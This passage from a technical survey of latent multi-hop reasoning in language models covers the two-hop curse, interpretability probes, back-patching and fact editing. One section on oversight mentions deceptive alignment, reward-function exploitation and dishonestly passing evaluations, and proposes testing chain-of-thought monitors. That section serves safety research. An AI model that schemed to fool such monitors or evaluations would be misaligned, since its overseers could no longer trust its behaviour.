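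A reader reported in a comment that Pythia 70B, a very small open language model, learned to match items across six kinds after training on 12 of the 30 possible directed links. This suggests that a network can connect new facts if each item appears in enough different relations. But the pattern of links the reader first proposed worked less well, and Gemma 3 1B failed the matching task when the reader trained only a small set of added weights. The reader has not published the details.

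Another commenter described related work, *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, which measures how much two-hop data transformers of different sizes can learn. The results support the hypothesis that a network must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions latently. With invented data, the commenter and colleagues found that a network could use a fact as the first hop only if some two-hop question in training had used it as the first hop, and likewise for the second hop. On this account, the models should fail on the 243 held-out triplets, because none of their facts appeared in a two-hop question during training. But the same was true of the invented facts in the semi-synthetic datasets, and Llama could still use some of them. The commenter noted this discrepancy and had no explanation for it.

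In all 17 datasets, the invented fact was the first hop and the familiar fact was the second. The example of a company's new chief executive has this form if the model learns of the appointment by fine-tuning but already knows where that person was born. The experiment does not show whether a model can go from a familiar fact to a new one, as when it has long known who runs the company but has just learned where that person was born. When the same commenter asked about this case, Balesni and colleagues replied that they had not tested it and pointed to *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), the paper whose semi-synthetic design they had built on.

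### What changed between the two versions

In the first version of their paper, Balesni and colleagues suggested that the two-hop curse might be a fundamental limitation of language models, like the reversal curse. As support, they tested nine leading models of the time on real-world questions compiled by Biran and colleagues, using only questions for which a model knew both facts. Without chain of thought, the models got every question wrong in more than half of the categories, but with it they answered at least some questions correctly in most categories. Balesni and colleagues speculated that models answered correctly without chain of thought mainly where pretraining documents had mentioned both facts together.

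A score of zero in a category is weaker evidence when the category is small. Each model was tested on 1,500 randomly drawn questions covering many categories. If the sample contains ten questions from a category, a model that can answer 10% of that category's questions will still get all ten wrong about a third of the time.

The revision kept the results for pairs of invented facts but changed the conclusion, because the semi-synthetic experiment contradicts the claim that models can never compose facts they learned separately. Balesni and colleagues now warn that experiments can understate models' ability to compose facts if the facts are taught in an artificial way, and can overstate it if models have memorized the answers.

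They also tested about twice as many models on real facts and found that the gap between immediate and chain-of-thought answers may be shrinking as models grow, though memorization could be part of the reason. More recent models do much better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly on a new test, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4.

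The original finding still stands for two invented facts in separate documents, but the term "two-hop curse" now has a broader meaning. Shi applies it to any new fact that a model can state but not reliably use, and describes Llama's 17% on the semi-synthetic test as a reproduction of the curse. Balesni and colleagues treat a similar score, 20%, as proof that latent composition exists. These readings are compatible, because a model may be able to combine facts this way and still fail most of the time.

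### The argument about oversight

The change in conclusions weakens the argument that limits on latent reasoning would make AI agents easier to oversee. In the first version, Balesni and colleagues extended that argument to hidden goals, which a model might need latent reasoning to pursue. Severe limits would therefore reduce the danger of deceptive alignment, in which a model merely appears to share its developers' aims.

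The revision is much more cautious. Balesni and colleagues note that questions about spouses and birthplaces differ from the reasoning that matters most for safety, such as how to exploit a flaw in a reward function or pass an evaluation dishonestly. The relevant facts in those cases may be in the prompt, and Llama could combine facts in its prompt without writing out the steps. They therefore recommend testing oversight directly, by having AI agents attempt realistic tasks while another model monitors their chains of thought, and checking whether the monitor catches misbehaviour.

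One forum reader thought such tests useful but objected to giving up on simpler experiments. The reader argued that clean limitations may still exist, even though this search for one produced a messy result. Balesni and colleagues accepted that they might have reacted too strongly to unexpected results. But they remained reluctant to draw conclusions about agents, because their experiments used simple questions and models that were not at the frontier, and because they could not explain why composition failed in some conditions and worked in others.

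## When the first fact is resolved too late in the network

The experiments on Russ and Hay did not show whether a failing model ever identifies the bridge entity. Researchers have found that the hidden states of pretrained models often do encode it. One explanation for the remaining failures is that the bridge entity appears too late, in a layer after the one that holds the second fact.

### Testing each hop separately

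*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) investigated this question before the SOCRATES study, which Yang also led. The earlier paper tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is his mother, Lula. The researchers devised a separate test for each hop.

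For the first hop, they applied the logit lens to the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of Wonder's name. They then changed the phrase so that it no longer described him, either by changing the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or by changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model identifies the singer, Wonder should be more probable after the original phrase than after the altered one. Changing the relation is the stricter control, because a song title may make its singer more probable regardless of the rest of the phrase.

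For the second hop, they tested whether a stronger representation of Wonder helps the model use what it knows about him. They moved the hidden state $x^{\ell}$ at the same token slightly in the direction that most increases the recall score from the first test:

$$\hat{x}^{\ell}(\alpha) = x^{\ell} + \alpha \, \nabla_{x^{\ell}} \mathrm{EntRec}(x^{\ell})$$

Here $\mathrm{EntRec}$ is the recall score and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. They then compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If the push brings the two sets of predictions closer, that counts as evidence of the second hop. Because the test compares predictions with each other, it works even when the model is wrong about who Wonder's mother is.

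Each test would succeed about half of the time by chance. At the best layer, the success rates were:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop grows with model size, while the evidence for the second stays roughly the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the compositionality gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely between types of question. When a prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the second-hop test succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, only 5 of the 52 question types reached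 that level.

The second hop may look weaker partly because of how it is tested. The first-hop test measures something the model does unaided, but the second-hop test changes the activations at a single layer, in a direction defined by one token of a name. If later layers read the bridge entity in some other form, this change will not affect how they use it. Yang and colleagues therefore say their results could be a lower bound.

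Another possible reason is that the model resolves the first fact too late to use it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, evidence of the first hop, measured by changing the song, was strongest in the last of the 32 layers, which leaves no later layer to look up the second fact. This is only a hint, because the logit lens works poorly on early layers and so cannot show when the bridge entity first appears.

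Models can sometimes complete both steps without writing them out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

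### The path from the bridge to the answer

Biran and colleagues tried to locate each stage of this path in six Llama and Pythia models. They first filtered their 82,020 questions to remove those a model could answer through a shortcut. They asked each model every question twice more, once without the source entity ("The spouse of the performer is") and once without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). If the model still gave the correct answer to either version, in this case "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model. This left between 70,000 and 74,000 questions for each model.

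From these they drew two samples per model. The successes were 172 to 656 questions, depending on the model, for which it got both the first fact and the two-hop answer right. The failures were 202 to 595 questions for which it knew both facts but got the two-hop answer wrong. They capped the number of questions for each type of bridge entity so that no single type dominated.

They then used Patchscopes to look for John Lennon at the last token of "Imagine", where the phrase describing the bridge entity ends. They inserted that token's state from each layer into every layer of the description prompt, sampled three descriptions each time, and counted a single mention of Lennon as enough. Among the successes, they could read the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. It first became readable between layers 5 and 9 on average in the models with 32 to 40 layers, and around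 layer 27 in Llama 3 70B, which has 80.

To find out when this information reaches the final word, "is", Biran and colleagues stopped "is" from attending to "Imagine", seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model lost the right answer. They also looked for Lennon in the hidden states at "is". At least one of these methods detected the information reaching "is" in 78% to 97% of the cases the models got right. In the smaller models, they first detected it between layers 10 and 15 on average.

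The answer, Yoko Ono in the example, could be read at "is" in 71% to 86% of the prompts the models got right, first appearing between layers 13 and 17 in the smaller models. In Llama 2 7B, the bridge stage occurred at layer 8.9 on average, the movement stage at layer 12.8 and the answer stage at layer 16.2. MLPs in the upper layers did most to promote the final token. This fits a finding, cited in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), that the second hop relies on late MLP layers.

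Averages in the right order don't prove that the network takes the steps one at a time. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with questions of up to four hops and found a different order in the longer ones. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token by layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. A model working strictly hop by hop would need the first bridge entity before it could reach the final answer.

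Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers, including candidates for the final answer, and that attention in deeper layers then selects among them. This early recall might also be a shortcut. They kept questions for which the model could recall each fact separately, which does not exclude memorized links between the first and last entities. In GPT-J, the weaker of their two models, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than disturbing them at the subject, which suggests that the model used some direct association.

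On two-hop questions, they found no inversion. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. Biran and colleagues found the same order in that model but at later layers, 8.9 for the bridge and 13.5 for the answer. The exact layer evidently depends on the questions and on how the researcher reads the states, so small differences between layers should be treated with caution.

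### Do failures resolve the bridge later?

If lateness causes the failures, the bridge entity should appear in higher layers when the model gets the answer wrong. Biran and colleagues report that this is generally so, but their six models vary a great deal:

| Model | Layers | Mean layer where the bridge is first readable, successes | Same, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
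| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Only Llama 3 8B has a delay of as much as three layers. In Llama 2 7B the delay is negligible, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appears slightly earlier in the failures. Even in Llama 3 8B, the bridge is readable well before the halfway point of the network. The averages also leave out every question for which Patchscopes never found the bridge, which is a different problem from the bridge appearing late. In Llama 2 7B, for instance, Patchscopes found the bridge in 56% of the successes but only 41% of the failures.

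Biran and colleagues found a larger difference in when information leaves the source entity. In five of the six models, it moved to the last token earlier in failures than in successes (layer 8.1 versus 12.8 in Llama 2 7B). They suggest that the network may pass information on before it has fully resolved the bridge entity. However, they used a looser criterion for failures. Because these cases had no correct answer that blocking attention could change, they counted any change in the generated text as an effect. This criterion is easier to meet in early layers, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.

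Another group sorted the errors by type. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, examined 200 two-hop examples from MQuAKE, a public set of multi-hop questions, and looked at typical failures in Llama 2 7B with the logit lens:

| What went wrong | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge never clearly appeared | Gave the United Kingdom or Italy as the nationality of the singer of "I Feel Love" (Donna Summer, an American) | 15% |
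| The model stopped at the bridge | Answered "France" when asked for a head of state | 36% |
| The bridge appeared too late | Gave Los Angeles or New York as the capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | 14% |
| The model took a shortcut | Gave Italy as the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia | 12% |

In the "Work from Home" example, the United States emerged only in the last layer, too late for the network to look up its capital. This is the kind of failure that the title *Hopping Too Late* describes, but it accounts for only 14%. In the most common type, the model had the bridge entity but gave it as the answer. In the example of that type, the logit lens showed France in the middle layers, though more weakly than when the question named France outright. Li and colleagues conclude that the model can fail because the bridge entity is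 absent, weak or late. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that higher layers often do not use a bridge entity the network has already retrieved.

### Sending a late state back to an earlier layer

To test the timing explanation directly, Biran and colleagues introduced a method called back-patching. They run the question once and save the hidden state at one token in some layer, say layer 20. They then run the question again, but insert the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer, say layer 8, and let the network continue. Layers 9 and above can now process a state that later layers have already worked on. If layer 10 holds the fact about Lennon's spouse, the network can retrieve it on this second pass.

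Back-patching needs no extra training and no knowledge of the bridge entity. It produced the right answer for many questions the models had failed:

| Failures repaired | At the end of the bridge's description ("Imagine") | At the last token ("is") |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
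| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These rates may include accidental successes, because Biran and colleagues tried every combination of a source layer and an earlier target layer and counted a question as repaired if at least one combination worked. A network with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 such combinations, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. If each of 496 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed for 39% of the questions.

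That calculation is a warning rather than an estimate, because neighbouring layers hold similar states and the attempts are therefore not independent. A disturbed network is also unlikely to produce "Yoko Ono" by accident, though accidents are more likely when the answer is one of a few common countries. Nor can the number of combinations explain the differences between models, because Pythia 6.9B has the fewest combinations and the highest rate of repair at "Imagine". In Llama 2 13B, the successes also formed the pattern one would expect if the network needed another pass through its lower layers. Inserting states from "Imagine" into the highest layers never worked, and at "is" the best results came from moving a state from an upper layer to a low one. Inserting states from unrelated questions in the same way would better show how often accidents happen.

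Back-patching kept 100% of the answers that were already correct, but the same counting rule makes this result almost automatic, because only one of the combinations had to leave the answer intact. To know whether the method is useful, a researcher would have to fix one combination in advance, apply it to new questions, and count both the wrong answers it corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, and that chain of thought would be far more effective if accuracy were the only aim.

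A repair may succeed because the lower layers hold the missing fact, as the timing account predicts, or because the extra layers strengthen a state that was too weak or incomplete. In all four Llama models, repairs at the last token worked at least slightly more often than repairs at "Imagine". Biran and colleagues take this as a sign that the main problem may lie in the stages at the last position, after the network has identified the bridge.

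The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a more permanent version of this idea, called back-attention. It lets lower layers reuse information that higher layers have computed at other positions, and it substantially improved accuracy on multi-hop questions.

### Repairs that supply the bridge

In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) repaired failures in the small and large versions of GPT-2 by giving the network the bridge entity itself. One of their prompts says that the largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of a country, which the model has to name. They converted the tokens of "The Great Barrier Reef" into a vector with the network's own output matrix and added a multiple of that vector to the output of one attention layer. This raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

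The best average improvement was a 424% increase in the probability of the right token, not in accuracy. On the larger of the two test sets, GPT-2 Large initially gave the right token a probability of about 0.2%, so a 424% increase would raise it to only about 1%. The models gave similarly low probabilities when the question named the bridge entity, so many of those failures may reflect missing knowledge. Injecting common words unrelated to the question usually lowered the probability of the right answer, so the content of the injection matters.

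Li and colleagues changed the weights instead. To check that the bridge entity affects the answer, they first erased its tokens from the hidden states in the middle layers, which made the right answer less probable. They then ran two questions through the network, one about the home country of the sport associated with Chinaglia and one that named association football directly, and copied individual parts of the second computation into the first. Copies from attention in the middle layers, around layers 18 and 19, helped most.

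Their method, called CREME, edits the output matrix of one of these attention layers. During the two-hop question, the edited matrix gives the output that the original gives when the question names association football. CREME chooses the edit that disturbs the rest of the matrix as little as possible. Li and colleagues report that the edit also helps with rephrased questions and with other questions that share the same first fact.

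Both repairs require someone who already knows the bridge entity, so neither can replace latent composition, but they do help show where it fails. If a network answers correctly after receiving the bridge in a middle layer, its remaining layers must be able to complete the second hop from there.

### How likely are the facts to be in the right order?

In a simple model where each fact is stored in a different, randomly chosen layer, the first of two facts is in an earlier layer than the second half of the time. A chain of three facts has six possible orders, and only one works. For a chain of $k$ facts, the probability of the right order is $1/k!$, or about 4% for four facts.

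Extra copies help considerably. Call the first fact A and the second B, and suppose that the network stores each of them twice. From the lowest layer to the highest, the four copies can occur in six orders: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA. The network needs at least one A below a B, and only BBAA lacks one, so the probability rises to 5/6. With $c$ copies of each fact it is

$$1 - \frac{1}{\binom{2c}{c}}$$

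For three copies this gives 95%. Longer chains remain harder:

| | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each | 1/2 (50%) | 1/6 (17%) |
| Two copies of each | 5/6 (83%) | 47/90 (52%) |

These figures are too high, because they assume that the network can use a fact in the next layer. Recalling a fact takes several layers, as the gaps between the stages of the path suggest. If the second fact had to be at least a quarter of the network's depth above the first, the probability with one copy of each fact would be $(1 - 0.25)^2 / 2$, or about 28%.

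Measured performance doesn't follow this model closely. On SOCRATES, the best language models scored far below 50% when the bridge was a year and far above 50% when it was a country. This model could explain both results only if the two kinds of fact were stored very differently. Training Llama to store the first of two invented facts in lower layers also didn't enable it to combine them. Layer order therefore looks like one of several obstacles.

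### Whether a network must store each fact twice

Random copies are a wasteful way to solve the ordering problem. A network could instead keep one complete set of facts in its lower layers for first hops and another in its upper layers for second hops. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, David Johnston, Sergio Sanz and Nora Belrose looked for signs of this arrangement by measuring how much a network of a given size can learn.

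Earlier research found that a well-trained transformer can memorize about 2 bits of information per parameter. If two-hop questions force a network to store every fact twice, it should be able to learn only about half as many facts. Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The questions were about fictional people who were randomly assigned 17 kinds of relation to one another.

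For a population of 1,000 people, naming one person takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. There are 17,000 single facts about relations and 289,000 possible two-hop questions that end in another person. Counting only these, a network would need:

| How the network answers | Information to store | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used for both hops | 170,000 bits | 85,000 |
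| Two copies of each fact | 340,000 bits | 170,000 |
| A separate memory of every two-hop answer | 2.9 million bits | 1.4 million |

The first method needs the least capacity, but an ordinary transformer cannot use the same layers twice within one forward pass. When the models had to answer immediately, the amount they learned was more consistent with storing two copies of the facts than with either alternative. When they could write out the bridge entity, they learned more than they could have with two copies, and nearly as much as one copy would allow.

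Two separate sets of facts would also explain why the models could answer a new two-hop question only when other two-hop questions in training had used each of its facts in the same position. Training on a fact as the first hop would not add it to the upper set.

The evidence is still indirect. On single facts, the models in the main experiment stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, and the measured curves for two-hop questions did not follow the predicted line exactly. Johnston and colleagues also trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the bridge entity from the hidden states. They expected this to be easier in networks that composed facts than in networks that had memorized every answer separately, but found no clear difference. The two kinds of network behaved differently and had different capacities, so either the probes missed something or the bridge takes a form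 that they cannot detect.

The memorizing networks appeared when people in the training data had only four kinds of relation instead of 17, so learning one two-hop answer reduced the total loss 2.5 times as much as learning one single fact. The small models filled their capacity with two-hop answers, leaving no room for the single facts. They had enough parameters to do better by composing facts, but they would first have had to forget answers they had already memorized.

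All of these models were tiny, and most had only four layers. The results suggest that models need extra storage to answer two-hop questions immediately, and a model with hundreds of billions of parameters might have room to do this for common facts. A network that runs the same layers twice could in principle avoid the extra storage, but *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that looped transformers still fail on some questions even when the bridge entity is available before the second pass.

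### What the formal limits cover

Some theoretical work appears to make a much stronger claim, that transformers cannot compose functions at all. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) consider a prompt that lists the mother of each of $n$ people and then the profession of each possible mother. The prompt ends with a question about the profession of John's mother. Answering it requires composing two functions, one from a person to their mother and one from a mother to her profession.

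They prove that a single attention layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ is the length of the vector each head produces and $p$ is the number of bits of precision. The right-hand side is the amount of information that the layer can carry from the list of professions to the position that has to answer. Each head passes on a weighted average, which consists of $d$ numbers and a total to divide them by.

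The layer has to form this average before it has identified John's mother, because that fact arrives through the same layer. The average would therefore have to preserve the professions of all $n$ possible mothers, which takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If the average can hold fewer bits than that, at least two different lists of professions must produce the same average. The layer then gives the same answer for both lists, so if John's mother has a different profession in each, at least one answer must be wrong.

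The theorem also gives a minimum error rate, averaged over all possible lists and questions:

$$\frac{n \log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3\, n \log_2 n}$$

A layer with 32 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16-bit precision can carry 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies only when the lists contain more than about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the layer must get at least 17% of the questions wrong. The theorem never guarantees an error rate above one third, however long the lists are.

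This result has little bearing on the Imagine question. The model in the theorem must read both functions from the prompt, whereas a language model has the facts about Lennon and Ono in its weights. The proof does not limit what the network can compute at a single position after attention, so it does not restrict the use of facts stored in MLPs. The theorem also covers only one layer. With a second layer, the network can find John's mother first and then use her name to look up the profession. Peng and colleagues state that the argument fails for multiple layers, although they suspect that deeper transformers share the weakness.

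Their theorem about transformers with many layers concerns other tasks, such as evaluating a large logical circuit or deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from one point to another. It also depends on unproved conjectures about how much can be computed with very little memory, and applies only as the problems become arbitrarily large. A follow-up, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), proves that deep transformers are limited in composing functions in sequence. The sequence in that proof gets longer as layers are added, so for a network with 32 layers, the task shown to be hard has far more than two hops.

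None of these theorems rules out a deep transformer combining two stored facts without writing out the steps. The small networks that Johnston and colleagues trained did this with four layers.

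## Why a newly taught fact can be stated but not used

To say where Russ's spouse was born, a network has to use "Hay" both as the answer to the first lookup and as the starting point of the second. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this double role causes the failure. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, training adjusts the network so that its final layers make "Hay" a probable output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, "Hay" enters at the first layer as part of the question. Neither kind of training requires the hidden state that produces "Hay" as an answer to resemble the one that forms when the network reads "Hay" as input. If the two differ, the network can complete the first hop without producing a state that the second hop can use.

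This would explain why the model succeeds when it writes out "Hay", or when a shared document lets it link Russ directly to Showing. But Balesni and colleagues present the idea as speculation and did not test it.

### The mismatch in small networks

Lin, Chen and Xu looked for this mismatch in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), using a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on invented facts. Suppose one fact leads from entity A to entity B, and another from B to C. They asked the model a question about the first fact, whose answer is B, and saved the hidden states at the position that produced the answer. They then inserted those states in place of B in a question about the second fact. A model that represented B the same way as an answer and as the subject of a question would answer C, but this one failed completely.

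Next, Lin and colleagues added training examples, which they call identity bridges, in which the network receives B and has to output B. These examples contain no new facts, but with them the inserted states began to work, and the network could answer two-hop questions it had never seen. Accuracy was close to 100% in several modern network designs when each starting entity led to only one bridge entity, and it fell steadily as that number rose to nine.

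These results only partly support the hypothesis. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network mostly succeeded by linking A to C in one step. They also note that pretrained models can already repeat a word they are given, which amounts to an identity bridge. Llama can presumably repeat "Hay", yet it could not combine the two facts about Hay, so being able to repeat a name is not enough.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* links success more closely to how the network represents the bridge entity. In another small network, two-hop accuracy rose as states for the same entity became interchangeable across different facts. The remaining failures arose in upper layers that had learned to turn a state into an output instead of looking up another fact.

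### Edited facts without their consequences

Much of the evidence on pretrained models comes from knowledge editing, in which researchers change a fact the model has learned, often by altering a few of its weights. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models also change their answers to questions that depend on the edited fact. For example, if an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?"

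Their main test used 3,000 chains of two to four facts, all of which GPT-J could recall. They changed between one and four facts in each chain, asked the resulting question in three wordings, and counted it as correct if the model answered any of them correctly:

| Method of editing GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions, immediate answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
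| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit a language model so that it placed the Space Needle in Paris. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers, and MEND uses a second network to calculate the changes. After being edited with MEMIT, GPT-J could state nearly all the new facts but correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions that depended on them.

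Chain of thought helped much less here than in the experiments on Russ and Hay. If the form of the bridge entity were the only problem, writing it down should have solved it, so some of these edits must also fail in another way, perhaps because the model does not recall the new fact in the middle of a longer text. Chain of thought helped more in a second test, which used real changes such as the new prime minister. After editing with MEND, GPT-J correctly answered 16.0% of those questions immediately and 38.2% with written reasoning.

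In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a broader test called RippleEdits. They scored an edit only if the model could state the new fact afterwards, and they used only test questions whose underlying facts the model had known before the edit. GPT-2 answered 35% to 39% of the questions that combined the new fact with another one when it was edited with ROME or MEMIT, and 14% to 17% when it was edited with MEND.

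Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", usually worked better than changing the model's weights. On recent facts, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters answered 75% of the questions that used the new fact as the first hop, compared with 48% after editing with ROME. This fits Balesni and colleagues' finding that Llama could combine facts given in its prompt.

Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of the Llama model's failures after ROME edits, across all types of test. The model gave its original answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. An edit can therefore stop a model from giving its old answer without getting it to give the new one.

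### Which edited questions test composition

Shi argues that many questions in these tests do not measure composition. Suppose an edit teaches a model that David Bowie performed "Imagine", and a question asks for the performer's spouse. The answer is Iman, whom the edit never mentions, so the model has to get from the song to Bowie and then use what it already knew about his marriage.

Suppose instead that the edit makes Iman John Lennon's spouse. The answer to the same question is again "Iman", but fine-tuning has now trained the model to produce that word. The model may answer correctly because it now tends to say "Iman" whenever someone asks about a spouse. Shi found signs of this overreach in Qwen2.5-7B. After one edit by fine-tuning, the model correctly answered only 42% of the questions it had previously got right about the same relation for other subjects.

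In Shi's main sample of 300 two-hop cases from MQuAKE, 241 end in the newly written answer. After plain fine-tuning, the three models Shi tested already answer 81% to 89% of such questions correctly. Shi therefore measures composition on 213 other questions, where the edited fact comes first and the model learned the second fact in pretraining. After plain fine-tuning, the models answer only about 30% of these correctly, although they can state 97% to 100% of the new facts.

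The wrong answers on these questions take two main forms. In the first, the fine-tuned model gives the new bridge entity instead of the final answer. After an edit that made the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, it gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country. In the second, the model gives the answer that was correct before the edit. After an edit that moved the origin of gelato from Italy to Portugal, it still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated.

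### Where the second hop uses the bridge

To find the layers in which the second hop needs the bridge entity, Shi started with unedited models. The prompt asks for a fact about a country but describes the country indirectly, for instance as a person's country of citizenship. Shi replaced the hidden state at the last token of that description, one layer at a time, with the state the same model forms for the country's name in a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". This supplies the bridge entity in the form it takes when the model has read its name:

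| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge described, no replacement | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Best single-layer replacement | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Bridge named in the prompt | 34% | 33% | 22% |
| Layers where replacement works well | 2–10 | 0–10 | 6–12 |

The accuracy figures in the bottom two rows are low partly because Shi did not first check that the models knew the second fact. The pattern across layers matters more. Replacement in early or middle layers recovers 60% to 90% of what naming the country would achieve, but replacement in late layers does little, so the second lookup evidently needs the entity before the late layers.

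Shi also tested how late in the network the bridge description is still used. The test took questions that the unedited models answered correctly and, from a chosen layer upward, blocked later tokens from attending to the bridge description. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, 99% of the correct answers survived when the block began at layer 24, but only 86% survived when it began at layer 22. Shi treats layer 24 as the point at which the second hop has finished using the bridge.

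The next step was to see what fine-tuning does to the bridge description in these layers. Shi measured the relative squared distance

$$\frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the description in the test question, and $e$ is the state that the unedited model forms in the same layer when it reads the new entity's name. A distance of 0 means the two are identical. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after fine-tuning, so the bridge had moved slightly away from the new entity.

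Shi also checked whether the state was closer to the new entity or the old one. It was closer to the new one in 23% of questions even before the model was trained on the new fact, so this comparison is noisy. After fine-tuning, the figure was 38%, so most bridges were still closer to the old entity, although the model could state the new fact.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which examined where networks retrieve fine-tuned facts. They taught models about invented films and their casts, then ran the pretrained models with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at chosen tokens and asked who had co-starred with an actor. The models used two routes. One added the new information at the actor's name, and the other retrieved it at the last token, using MLPs in the final layers. A fact that depends on the second route is retrieved too late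 to be used in another lookup. In some cases, though, the first route was enough by itself, so fine-tuning does not always confine a new fact to the final layers.

### Repairing the bridge after fine-tuning

If the bridge is the faulty part, replacing it should restore the second hop. Shi tested this in the fine-tuned models, including those from several competing training methods, by replacing the hidden state at the end of the bridge description with the one the unedited model forms when it reads the new entity. On Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. It rose to 35–45% on Llama 3 and 45–51% on Qwen3. Inserting the hidden state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the correct answers did not come from merely disturbing the hidden state.

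The repair supplies the bridge entity from outside, as the earlier repairs by Sakarvadia et al. and Li et al. did. It shows that much of the mechanism for the second hop survives fine-tuning, but not that the model had retrieved the new entity and merely represented it in the wrong form. Some damage also remains, since the same replacement gives 68% in the unedited Qwen2.5. About 14 points of the shortfall must therefore come from something other than the bridge state at that layer.

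### Training the bridge to match a known entity

Shi turned this diagnosis into a training method called LEGIBLE. It starts with ordinary fine-tuning on a sentence that states the new fact and six paraphrases of it. It then adds a term that pulls the bridge towards the new entity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here $s$ is the subject of the edit, $o$ is the new entity, and $d(s)$ is a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". The state $h_t(d(s))$ comes from the model being trained, at the last token of the description in layer $t$, and $e_t(o)$ comes from the unedited model as it processes "This is about Latvia". The term is the same distance as before, but training now reduces it, so the model's internal representation of the description becomes more like that of "Latvia".

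That term alone might turn every skater into a Latvian, so a second one holds other subjects in place:

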